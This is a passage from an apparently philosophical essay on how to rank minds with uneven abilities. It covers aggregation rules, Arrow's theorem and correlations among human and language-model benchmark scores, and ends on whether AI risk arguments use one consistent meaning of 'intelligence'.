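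Another rule is to count the abilities on which a mind reaches some threshold. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, discuss the linguist Sassoon's suggestion that "intelligent" works this way. They object that one mind can be better than another at everything and still reach the threshold on the same number of abilities. If the threshold is 9, for instance, B and C both reach it on none, so the rule ranks them as equally intelligent.

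### Fourati's average over many rules

Fourati averages the score over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value. On this measure, A scores higher than B, 6.22 to 5.89.

However, this replaces the choice of one value with the choice of a range. Fourati stops at −1 because stricter rules depend almost entirely on the weakest ability. This reason is sensible, but it doesn't justify −1 exactly. If we averaged from −3 to 1, B would lead by 5.79 to 5.62.

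Fourati applies his measure to the ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025. GPT-4 scores 7 out of 100 on this measure, compared with 27 on the plain average, and GPT-5 scores 24, compared with 58. Hendrycks and colleagues' own scores for GPT-5 add up to 57. These figures describe models from 2023 and 2025 and don't show what later models can do.

The scores fall so far because GPT-5 has a zero for storing long-term memories and GPT-4 has four zeros. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however good the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, but the score is still close to zero for nearly all negative values of $p$, which make up half of his range. Even a machine with full marks on nine abilities and a zero on the tenth would score below 40, although its plain average would be 90.

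The size of that tiny number also matters. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 39 if we count its zero as 1 point out of 100, but about 15 if we count it as a millionth of full marks, even though almost no memory test could distinguish those two levels.

A small improvement in the weakest ability can have a similarly large effect. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 out of 100 for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its plain average would be only 3 points higher, but its score on his measure would rise from 24 to roughly 55. That rise is reasonable if you think GPT-5's inability to store memories was holding back everything else, but otherwise it looks exaggerated.

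Fourati thinks the lower scores are more realistic because they are closer to the results of some very hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's score of 24 is near the 18% that GPT-5 Pro got on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-4's score of 7 is near the 6% it got on the BIG-Bench Extra Hard test. This is weak evidence, because a model's percentage depends on how hard the test's designers made the questions. With easier puzzles, the plain average could have been the closer match.

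He also applies the measure to four other models' scores on 17 tests, taken from Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. No model got a zero on any of these tests. Gemini 3 Pro's plain average is about 72, and its score falls only to 67 under the measure.

Two of the other models in this comparison show the same pattern as A and B. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher plain average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 58 to 57, but it scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, while Claude scored 36.2%. Claude leads by about 42 to 40 on the geometric mean and by about 17 to 11 on the harmonic mean.

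### The objection that every score is arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single way of combining abilities is the right one. They imagine a Model X that divides thinking into types of task, weights them, tests a system on each, and combines the results. It might also penalise severe incompetence, as Fourati's measure does. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

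They think that defining intelligence in terms of goals doesn't solve the problem. They themselves define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight them. People do well in towns and badly in the deep sea, so a test that favours towns would be as unfair to a dolphin as a test in the sea would be to us. Legg and Hutter's formula does give each agent a single number, but only after somebody has chosen the reference machine that weights the environments.

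The objection is right about the number 3.56 and about the order of A and B, which are close enough that a reasonable change of weights or rule could reverse them. But that doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. C is last on the plain average, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the weakest ability, and it would be last with any positive weights, so preferring Model Y to Model X is no reason to dispute C's position.

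Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a judgement of this kind themselves when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". So a comparison can be sound even when there is no uniquely correct scale. They could reply that future machines will resemble A and B rather than C when we compare them with people, because their designs are so unlike ours that we will still outperform them at some things. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about machines and doesn't follow from the arbitrariness of scores.

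### Arrow's theorem applied to abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think too many rules are equally plausible. A theorem about voting suggests a different problem, that no rule is acceptable. The theorem comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) described the field's central question as how to reach sensible judgements about a society when its members differ so much.

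Kenneth Arrow proved the theorem in 1951. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply it to words such as "healthy" and "intelligent" by treating each ability like a voter's ballot, which ranks the minds from best to worst. We might want any rule that combines these rankings to meet six conditions.

- It uses only the order of the minds on each ability, and doesn't compare levels on different abilities.
- It ranks every pair of minds, allowing ties, and its rankings never go in a circle.
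- It works for any possible set of ability profiles.
- If one mind is ahead of another on every ability, it ranks higher.
- The ranking of two minds depends only on their own levels, and not on any third mind.
- No single ability always decides the ranking.

Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can meet all six conditions when there are three or more minds.

One natural rule breaks the fifth condition. It gives each mind a point for every mind it beats on each ability, and half a point for every tie. A gets 6.5 points, B gets 5 and C gets 0.5. Now suppose we add two minds that score 1 on planning, learning and communication, and 5 and 6 on memory. A and B both beat them on the first three abilities, but only B beats them on memory. B now has 13 points to A's 12.5, so adding two much weaker minds has reversed the order of A and B.

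If the majority of abilities decides each pair instead, A beats B by three to one. But that rule can rank minds in a circle, as happened with W, X, Y and Z when we allowed one exception to dominance. We could also rank minds by planning alone, which breaks the sixth condition. That might be right for an argument about planning, but it would be a strange account of intelligence.

Using a panel of experts doesn't remove the difficulty. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* deals with several people who each rank options along several dimensions. Even if their rankings on each dimension fit a simple pattern called single-peakedness, any procedure that meets conditions like Arrow's lets one dimension decide the outcome.

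Because people successfully use phrases like "more intelligent" all the time, D'Ambrosio and Hedden infer that at least one of the conditions doesn't apply, rather than that such phrases are meaningless. Perhaps the rule doesn't have to work for every set of profiles. They suggest that very high verbal intelligence rarely goes with extremely poor spatial reasoning, so a rule for people could ignore that combination. But similar impossibility results hold for some narrower sets of profiles. This approach is also least promising for machines, whose profiles can be as uneven as GPT-5's.

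### Scales that carry more than order

D'Ambrosio and Hedden find it more promising to give up the first condition. Arrow's rule takes into account that A beats B at planning, but not by how much. If we can measure the gaps, and compare a gap in planning with a gap in memory, then a weighted average meets the other five conditions, as long as more than one ability has a positive weight. Adding the two feeble minds doesn't affect the averages of A and B.

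If each scale has a true zero but we have no common unit, we can multiply the scores instead of adding them. A weighted product gives each ability an exponent as its weight:

$$P^{w_P} \times L^{w_L} \times C^{w_C} \times M^{w_M}$$

In this formula, $P$, $L$, $C$ and $M$ are a mind's scores for planning, learning, communication and memory. With equal weights, the formula gives their geometric mean. Marking memory out of 20 now multiplies every mind's total by the same factor, so A stays ahead of B.

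A change of unit can reverse a ranking based on plain averages. The geometric mean avoids this problem, but its ranking can reverse when the zero point changes. If we decide that a memory score of 2 represents no memory, and so subtract 2 from every mind's memory score, A's geometric mean falls to 4.74 and B's to 5.48, which puts B ahead. The plain averages fall to 6.25 and 5.5, and A's lead is unchanged.

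How we measure an ability limits how we can combine it with others. The number of items that a mind can recall has a true zero. Ability in the logistic formula for task success does not, because adding the same number to every mind's ability and every task's difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. A geometric mean of abilities measured this way would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* similarly reports that the existence of attractive rules for combining dimensions of human well-being depends on how well we can measure each dimension and compare it with the others.

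A list of abilities may also mix several kinds of scale. We could count how many items a mind recalls, use the logistic formula for planning, and have judges grade communication only as poor, fair or good. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. The theorem assumes that we can't compare abilities measured on different kinds of scale, and that a rule for ranking minds shouldn't be infinitely sensitive to tiny changes. Combined with conditions much like Arrow's, these assumptions force the rule to ignore all abilities except those measured on one kind of scale. For example, it might rank minds by memory alone, without using planning or communication even to break ties.

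Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on a confusion between numbers and the things they measure. If all the memory scores double, every mind may now remember twice as much, or the tester may have started counting in half-items. The ranking may change in the first case but shouldn't in the second. The theorem's conditions treat the two cases alike because they deal only with the numbers. A rule that keeps track of the units can use a fixed exchange rate, such as counting five extra recalled items as equal to a certain improvement in planning.

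That reply seems right, but it allows many rules for combining abilities into a coherent overall score. The mathematics doesn't determine how much a gain in one ability should count against a loss in another, so we still need a reason to choose one score over another.

### Rankings on which reasonable weightings agree

Sen proposed a way to make comparisons without settling on exact weights. He asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, a question we can answer without a precise method of comparing people's welfare. His intersection method ranks one option above another only if the first scores higher under every weighting we consider reasonable.

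Suppose we think each ability deserves a weight between 15% and 35%. Equal weights put A ahead of B. But if memory and learning get 35% each and the other two get 15% each, B is slightly ahead. Their order depends on the weighting, so A and B stay unranked relative to each other. Both rank above C under every weighting in the range.

The intersection method can also rank pairs that strict dominance can't. Suppose C improves its memory from 3 to 4, slightly above A's, so that A no longer dominates it. A is still far ahead on everything else and has the higher weighted average whenever memory's weight is below 75%. The intersection method still ranks A above C.

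Fourati's comparison of models on 17 tests includes a real case of this. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.1 on 16 tests but lost on a coding test by 76.2% to 76.3%, so it doesn't dominate GPT-5.1. But its weighted average is higher unless the coding test gets more than 88% of the weight, and a measure of general ability that gave one coding test that much weight would be hard to defend.

If we treat every positive weighting as reasonable, the intersection method gives the same results as dominance, because a mind that is ahead on even one ability scores higher when nearly all the weight is on that ability. The method ranks more pairs as we rule out more weightings, and it ranks every pair if we accept only one. It also never ranks minds in a circle, because if every reasonable weighting puts one mind above a second and the second above a third, every one also puts the first above the third.

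We can accept different rules for combining abilities as well as different weights. If we accept both the plain average and the harmonic mean, A and B are unranked even with equal weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that the set of reasonable weightings is arbitrary too. But a ranking that holds across a wide set doesn't depend on the set's exact limits. The order of A and the improved C is the same whether we cap memory's weight at 35%, 40% or 50%. The objection is serious only for pairs like A and B, whose order changes within the range of reasonable weightings. Someone arguing that a machine is more intelligent than people can use this method if they state which weightings they accept and show that the machine is ahead on all of them.

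### What to say about the remaining pairs

Philosophers disagree about how to describe pairs like A and B. On one view, neither is more intelligent and they aren't equally intelligent either, so the ranking leaves them unordered.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that the comparison is vague. "More intelligent" could mean any of several acceptable ways to combine abilities, and our use of the words doesn't pick out one of them. On this view, either A is at least as intelligent as B or B is at least as intelligent as A, but there may be no fact about which. Their theory doesn't require this view and also allows for gaps.

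Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two things can be "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equally good. Her examples include the artists Mozart and Michelangelo, and careers in accounting and skydiving. She is writing about value, but we can apply the idea to intelligence.

Suppose we judge that neither A nor B is more intelligent. If they were exactly equal, raising A's planning from 8 to 8.1 would put it ahead. But it seems more natural to say we still couldn't tell which is more intelligent, which suggests they weren't equal. This argument alone doesn't establish parity, because A and B might be incomparable. *Parity and Comparability* explains that Chang also has to show that such pairs are comparable, and that vagueness doesn't account for them.

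To show that they are comparable, she uses a chain of small changes. In our example, A is comparable with C because it is more intelligent. We can turn C into B by improving one ability at a time in tiny steps. If a tiny step in one ability can never make two comparable minds incomparable, then A must also be comparable with B.

Elson objects in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The argument resembles the old one that adding one grain of sand can't turn a non-heap into a heap, so no amount of sand is ever a heap. The objection seems strong. Anyone who ranks minds only by dominance will also reject the claim about tiny steps, because A dominates C when C's memory is 3 but not when it is 3.1.

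We should compare minds like A and B under one rule at a time, rather than give each a range of scores and leave them unranked if the ranges overlap. Across the rules in the table above, A's range would be 3 to 6.75 and B's would be 5 to 6. Such ranges hide clear cases. A twin of A that was a tenth of a point better at everything would dominate A, but the two would be left unranked because their ranges would overlap almost completely. Chang also argues, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, that ranges can't represent parity.

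If a machine stands to people as A stands to B, we can't assert on any of these views that the machine is more intelligent. But someone who thinks the comparison is vague can still reason by cases, showing that a conclusion follows both if the machine is at least as intelligent as people and if people are at least as intelligent as the machine. This argument doesn't work for someone who thinks there is a gap, because they can't assume that at least one of the cases holds.

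## Testing whether abilities rise together

Pairs like A and B are hard to rank because each mind is better than the other at something. How often such pairs occur depends on whether minds that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, scores on two tests rise together along a straight line. At 0, they have no tendency to rise together, and below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

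### What correlation changes

Correlation makes dominance more common. Treating abilities as coin tosses gave about a 0.2% chance that one of two minds dominates the other on a list of ten. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, and scores follow a bell curve, the chance rises to 2 in 11, or about 18%. The same chance arises in a race between eleven equally good runners. The other ten runners' leads over the eleventh have a correlation of 0.5, because they all depend on the eleventh runner's time. All ten leads go the same way only if the eleventh runner comes first or last, which has a 2 in 11 chance.

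Correlation between abilities also makes their weights matter less. Suppose one person thinks that only the first five of ten abilities count towards intelligence, and another thinks that only the last five do. If the abilities are unrelated, the two people's overall scores for a group of minds will be unrelated too. But if every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.7, their overall scores will have a correlation of about 0.92, so they will agree about most minds even though their lists have no abilities in common.

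We can also use correlations to estimate abilities that nobody has tested. This is useful for the risk argument because nobody can safely test whether a machine could overthrow a government. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.7, one accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.7 squared is 0.49). Knowing one would therefore improve an estimate of the other, but the estimate could still be far off.

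### Factor analysis

Psychologists summarise many correlations with factor analysis, the method behind the CHC model. Many studies of AI use principal component analysis, a closely related method that is easier to explain. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

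If every pair of $n$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variation is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

The formula comes from adding up variances, which measure how widely scores spread. If we scale every test to have a variance of 1, the total variance is $n$. Each test contributes 1 to the variance of the summed scores, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of tests contributes $r$. The first component is the sum of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which divides the variance by $n$ and leaves $1 + (n-1)r$. Dividing this by the total variance, $n$, gives the first component's share.

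Here are the results for ten tests, with the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds dominates the other.

| Correlation between tests | First component's share | Chance of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 61% |

Even unrelated tests have a first component, and its share of the variance is larger when there are fewer tests. With four unrelated tests it would be 25%, and in a small sample it would be higher by chance. Analysts therefore often compare their components with those from a table of random numbers of the same size. Factor analysis tries to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so its percentages aren't exactly comparable with those from principal components.

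### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor in 1904 to explain why people's scores on very different mental tests were correlated. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people. It also cites evidence that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another, so the result doesn't depend much on which set a psychologist uses.

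In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander puts the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at 0.72, close to the 0.76 he gives for the grip strength of people's stronger and weaker hands. But he also mentions that Garry Kasparov once scored 135 on an IQ test, which is very high but lower than you would expect of the best chess player in the world.

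A general factor of this size still leaves most pairs of people unranked by dominance. On ten tests, a share of 40% to 60% corresponds to correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56, and one person would dominate the other in roughly a tenth to a fifth of pairs. The general factor supports statements about what usually happens and makes the choice of weights less important, but it doesn't put people in a single order.

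Psychologists also disagree about what produces the correlations. One theory is that they have a common cause, such as the speed or efficiency of a person's neurons. Godfrey Thomson proposed another in 1916, that each test uses many small mental processes and different tests share some of them. If every test draws on a random half of a large pool of unrelated processes, any two tests share about half of the processes they use, and their scores correlate at about 0.5.

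Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third theory in 2006, in which abilities support one another as they grow. For example, a good memory helps a child learn words, and a large vocabulary makes it easier to remember what people say. In a version of their model with two abilities, each ability settles at its own natural limit plus a fraction of the other's level. If the limits are 10 and 6 and the fraction is 0.3, the abilities settle at about 13.0 and 9.9. If the two limits vary by the same amount across people but are uncorrelated, the levels people reach will still have a correlation of about 0.55.

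All three theories predict positive correlations, so the correlations alone can't show which is right. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. If one property makes people better at everything, a machine with a great deal of some similar property might also be better at everything. But if human abilities are correlated because they support one another throughout childhood, a machine that learned one skill in isolation might improve very little at others.

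### Apes, children and other animals

A factor that explains how people differ from one another may not explain how people differ from other species. In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests involved the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others involved dealing with people, such as copying a solution or using a pointing gesture to find something.

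The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% on the physical tests. On the social tests, the children got about 74% and the chimpanzees about half that. If one general ability had put the children ahead, we would expect them to lead on both kinds of test. The children were very young, so adult humans may still be better than chimpanzees at physical problems. But the results suggest that one species can pull ahead of another in some abilities long before the rest.

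Also in 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues found more support for a general ability. In a ranking of primates that pooled the results of many published experiments, overall brain size predicted a group's position better than brain size relative to body size did. Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2017 and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but they wanted further tests of whether the statistical factor measured that.

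These findings can all be true, because bigger brains may improve performance on most tasks across many kinds of primate even if two of those species differ mainly in social skill. Together, they show that an average trend among animals is a poor guide to how one new kind of mind will compare with another.

In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported a memory test of Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were visible for a fifth of a second, he was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students.

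However, Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that people could match him after practice, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson raised the same objection in 2010. Ayumu may still have an unusual memory, but the original comparison couldn't show how much of his advantage came from practice.

### Correlations among language models

Most recent research on AI treats language models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) as the tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. Developers report different benchmarks, so only 23% of the possible scores were available. The first component ranked models by general capability, and all 133 benchmarks counted positively towards it. Among 42 models with scores on the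 same four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation.

They also tested whether known scores could predict unknown ones by hiding some scores and estimating them from the rest, using two components. The median error was 4.6 points. Five well-chosen benchmarks were enough to estimate the others with a median error of 3.9 points. For each of 27 newer models, they used only older models' scores and five of the new model's own, and the median error was 4.8 points.

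This is good evidence that scores on some benchmarks can predict scores on others, even for the next models released. But half of the errors were larger than the median, and risk assessors need to know when a model is surprisingly strong at something. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also point out that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails.

Other studies have also found that models' scores tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. The correlation was 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for those in the same field.

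Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. The correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age. Likewise, a model from 2019 will do worse than a model from 2025 on almost any test.

Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting the score that each model's release date would predict. In 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, this reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was then 0.71. So newer models' higher scores explain some of the pattern but far from all of it. Among the four models released from September 2024 onwards, the share was only 64%, on four benchmarks. That could be an early sign of specialisation, but four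 models are too few to tell.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number for general capability. The index uses the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve, like the earlier one for task success. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 should score about 27% and a model at 150 about 73%. We can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

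Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so the difference doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Epoch says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the gaps between scores depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. If so, the index can rank models, but it can't show whether a machine is as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

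The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate cyber index. A risk assessor who used only the general index would have to infer cyber ability, one of the most dangerous abilities, from tests of other skills.

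Epoch also has separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. They can show that a model is better in one field than its general score would suggest. They can't show whether these abilities have improved at the same rate, because Epoch rescales both indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that the general dimension doesn't explain. The first component, the general one, accounted for about half of the variation in the data behind the ECI. The second was borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but worse at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

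The pattern has partly persisted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than expected from their general scores. Their weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general level. This uneven profile seems to reflect a company's priorities more than a law about which abilities can go together.

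Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found a second component, but theirs has coding and long documents on one side and competition mathematics and web search on the other. It makes sense that the details change when the models and benchmarks do.

Krakauer looked for specialisation differently, by subtracting the first component from the five benchmark scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. He concludes that general ability had been hiding specialised ones. But the subtraction itself would produce roughly this average. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25.

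After the subtraction, hard mathematics and graduate-level science still had a correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and writing code had one of 0.53. These look like two groups of related skills, though the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Language models raise the same difficulty as Ayumu, since a model may do well on a benchmark only because its developer trained it on similar questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by training every model on the same practice questions for a benchmark before testing it. They did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 separately trained models.

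They measured how well two benchmarks agreed using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks on average put roughly 76% of pairs in the same order without the extra training and 88% with it. The first component's share rose from 70% to 86%.

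The change was sometimes large. For one benchmark of factual questions, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also brought rankings closer together with a method that needs no separate training data.

So unequal preparation explains much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But all 61 models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions. The results may not carry over to the largest models or to tasks that take weeks.

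Extra training also changes what the test measures, from what a model can do now to what it could easily learn to do. Testing without extra training is the way to find out whether a released model can help with an attack today, while testing after it is better for judging what the developer could turn the model into by next month. Abilities rise together most closely when they are measured after extra training.

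### Why models' abilities rise together

The amount of computation used in training is an obvious possible common cause. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to score higher on the first component. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis of language models often measures size rather than ability. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and removed the dominant factor.

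Kearns's result is consistent with the correlations being real. If bigger models are better at nearly everything, "more capable" is a fair summary of how they differ. But the result does mean that the correlations depend on how developers spend their resources. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mathematical skill was associated mainly with the amount of training data, while common-sense reasoning was associated more with model size. A developer who increased only the training data or only the model size might get a model with more uneven abilities.

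Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. AlphaGo fits the contingent world, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models seemed to fit the deep world, because learning to predict ordinary text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

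Epoch sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Claude's uneven profile. It would also count developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as evidence, except that such training might improve other abilities too. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training data. That would be a good test, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Researchers could get closer to the answer by training copies of one model on one ability and checking which others improve.

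### When the pattern might not hold

Abilities can rise together within each of two groups and still not rise together when the groups are combined. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while for many language models the reverse has been true. Here is a simplified example with made-up scores out of 10.

| | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
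| Person 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Machine 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Machine 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Machine 3 | 4 | 9 |

The correlation is 1 among the people and 1 among the machines, but about −0.81 across all six. Dominance ranks everyone within each group, but no member of either group dominates a member of the other. The general factor in people and the general dimension in language models could therefore both be real without showing how the two kinds of mind compare.

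Machines could still come to dominate the people in this example if the machines' puzzle scores kept rising. But we would have to measure those scores rather than infer them from progress in science. The ECI can't replace that measurement, because it reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems rather than for people.

The choice of tests also matters. Krakauer and Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe two earlier studies of language models that reached different conclusions. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) among 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such conflicts arise because factor analysis needs a wide enough range of tests, which psychologists took decades to assemble for people.

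Some tests can also be correlated beyond what a single general factor explains. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor, but it did not fully account for the positive correlation between a school arithmetic test and a general knowledge test that included science and mathematics questions. Individual models can also move up or down even when the overall order is stable. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the mix of subjects in a test, many models changed rank, and some pairs swapped places.

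Future machines may not show the same correlations between abilities. Every system in these studies is a language model, and most learned from similar text using similar methods. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted newer models well, but those were successors to the models in their data. A machine that learned mainly by running chemistry experiments might have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses. The past correlations would give us no good reason to think it was either persuasive or unpersuasive.

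### Realist and pluralist readings

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers interpret the same results differently because they assume different things about what intelligence is. It describes a realist and a pluralist position, with many possible views in between.

| | Realist | Pluralist |
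|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | One universal process that minds carry out more or less well | Many processes that share no common measure |
| How to study it | Look for the universal process | Study each mind in the surroundings that shaped it |
| Comparing unlike minds | Possible, by how closely each approaches the universal process | Impossible or meaningless |
| The general factor in people | A real capacity | A useful statistical construct |
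| Bigger models do better on many tests | Evidence of progress towards general intelligence | Improvement on those particular tests |
| Main worry about AI | Superintelligence | Different dangers in different fields |

They illustrate the dispute with desert ants, which find their way home by tracking how far and in which directions they have walked. This works well in a bare desert but would work badly in a forest. A realist can say that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a good route, by different methods. A pluralist answers that "finding a good route" is our description of what the ant does, and that ants and people face different problems because they are different creatures in different surroundings.

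The correlations don't show that the realist's universal process exists. A common cause outside the mind, such as the size of a company's budget, would produce them too, and so would Thomson's overlapping processes or van der Maas's abilities that support one another. Realists need further evidence, such as a finding that changing one mechanism improves many unrelated abilities at once.

The pluralist's claim that we can't compare unlike minds is too strong. When a rat and a computer program each have to fetch a key before opening a door, we can count how often each succeeds, even if they perhaps don't face the same problem in any deep sense. If people and machines compete for the same research grant, we can ask which wins more often without deciding whether they think in comparable ways. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out that if every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts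 as intelligent, then nearly every living thing is intelligent and the word stops being useful.

A risk argument doesn't depend on which side is right. Even if there is no universal process, a developer with enough money could improve each ability separately until its machine outperformed us on a long list of them. Epoch thinks developers could keep raising every benchmark this way as long as they can get the right data and enough computation. But which side is right affects what we can infer along the way. In the deep world, a machine that became much better at AI research would probably become better at persuasion without anyone intending it. In the contingent world, somebody would have to train it to persuade, or it would have to train itself.

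## Keeping one meaning of intelligence through the argument

We can check by substitution whether a risk argument keeps one meaning of intelligence from start to finish.

1. Write out the chosen definition in full.
2. Put it in place of "intelligence" in every premise, and change related words such as "smarter" and "superintelligent" to match.
3. Ask whether each premise is still plausible.
4. If a premise is plausible only under a different definition, add a premise that connects the two definitions, and defend that premise too.

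Someone might argue that a chess program is more intelligent than any person, that anything more intelligent than any person would run a company better, and that a chess program would therefore run a company better than any person. The second premise is false if "more intelligent" means "better at chess", and the first is false if it means "better at planning, learning, communication and memory". A premise that anything better at chess is also better at those four abilities would connect the two meanings, but nobody would believe it. In arguments about superintelligence, the premise needed to connect the meanings is often harder to judge and may be true.

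### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon apply this kind of test to the two premises of the standard argument, the claim about loss of control and the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Loss of control requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself. Bostrom encourages this second reading, because his 2012 statement of the thesis took intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning".

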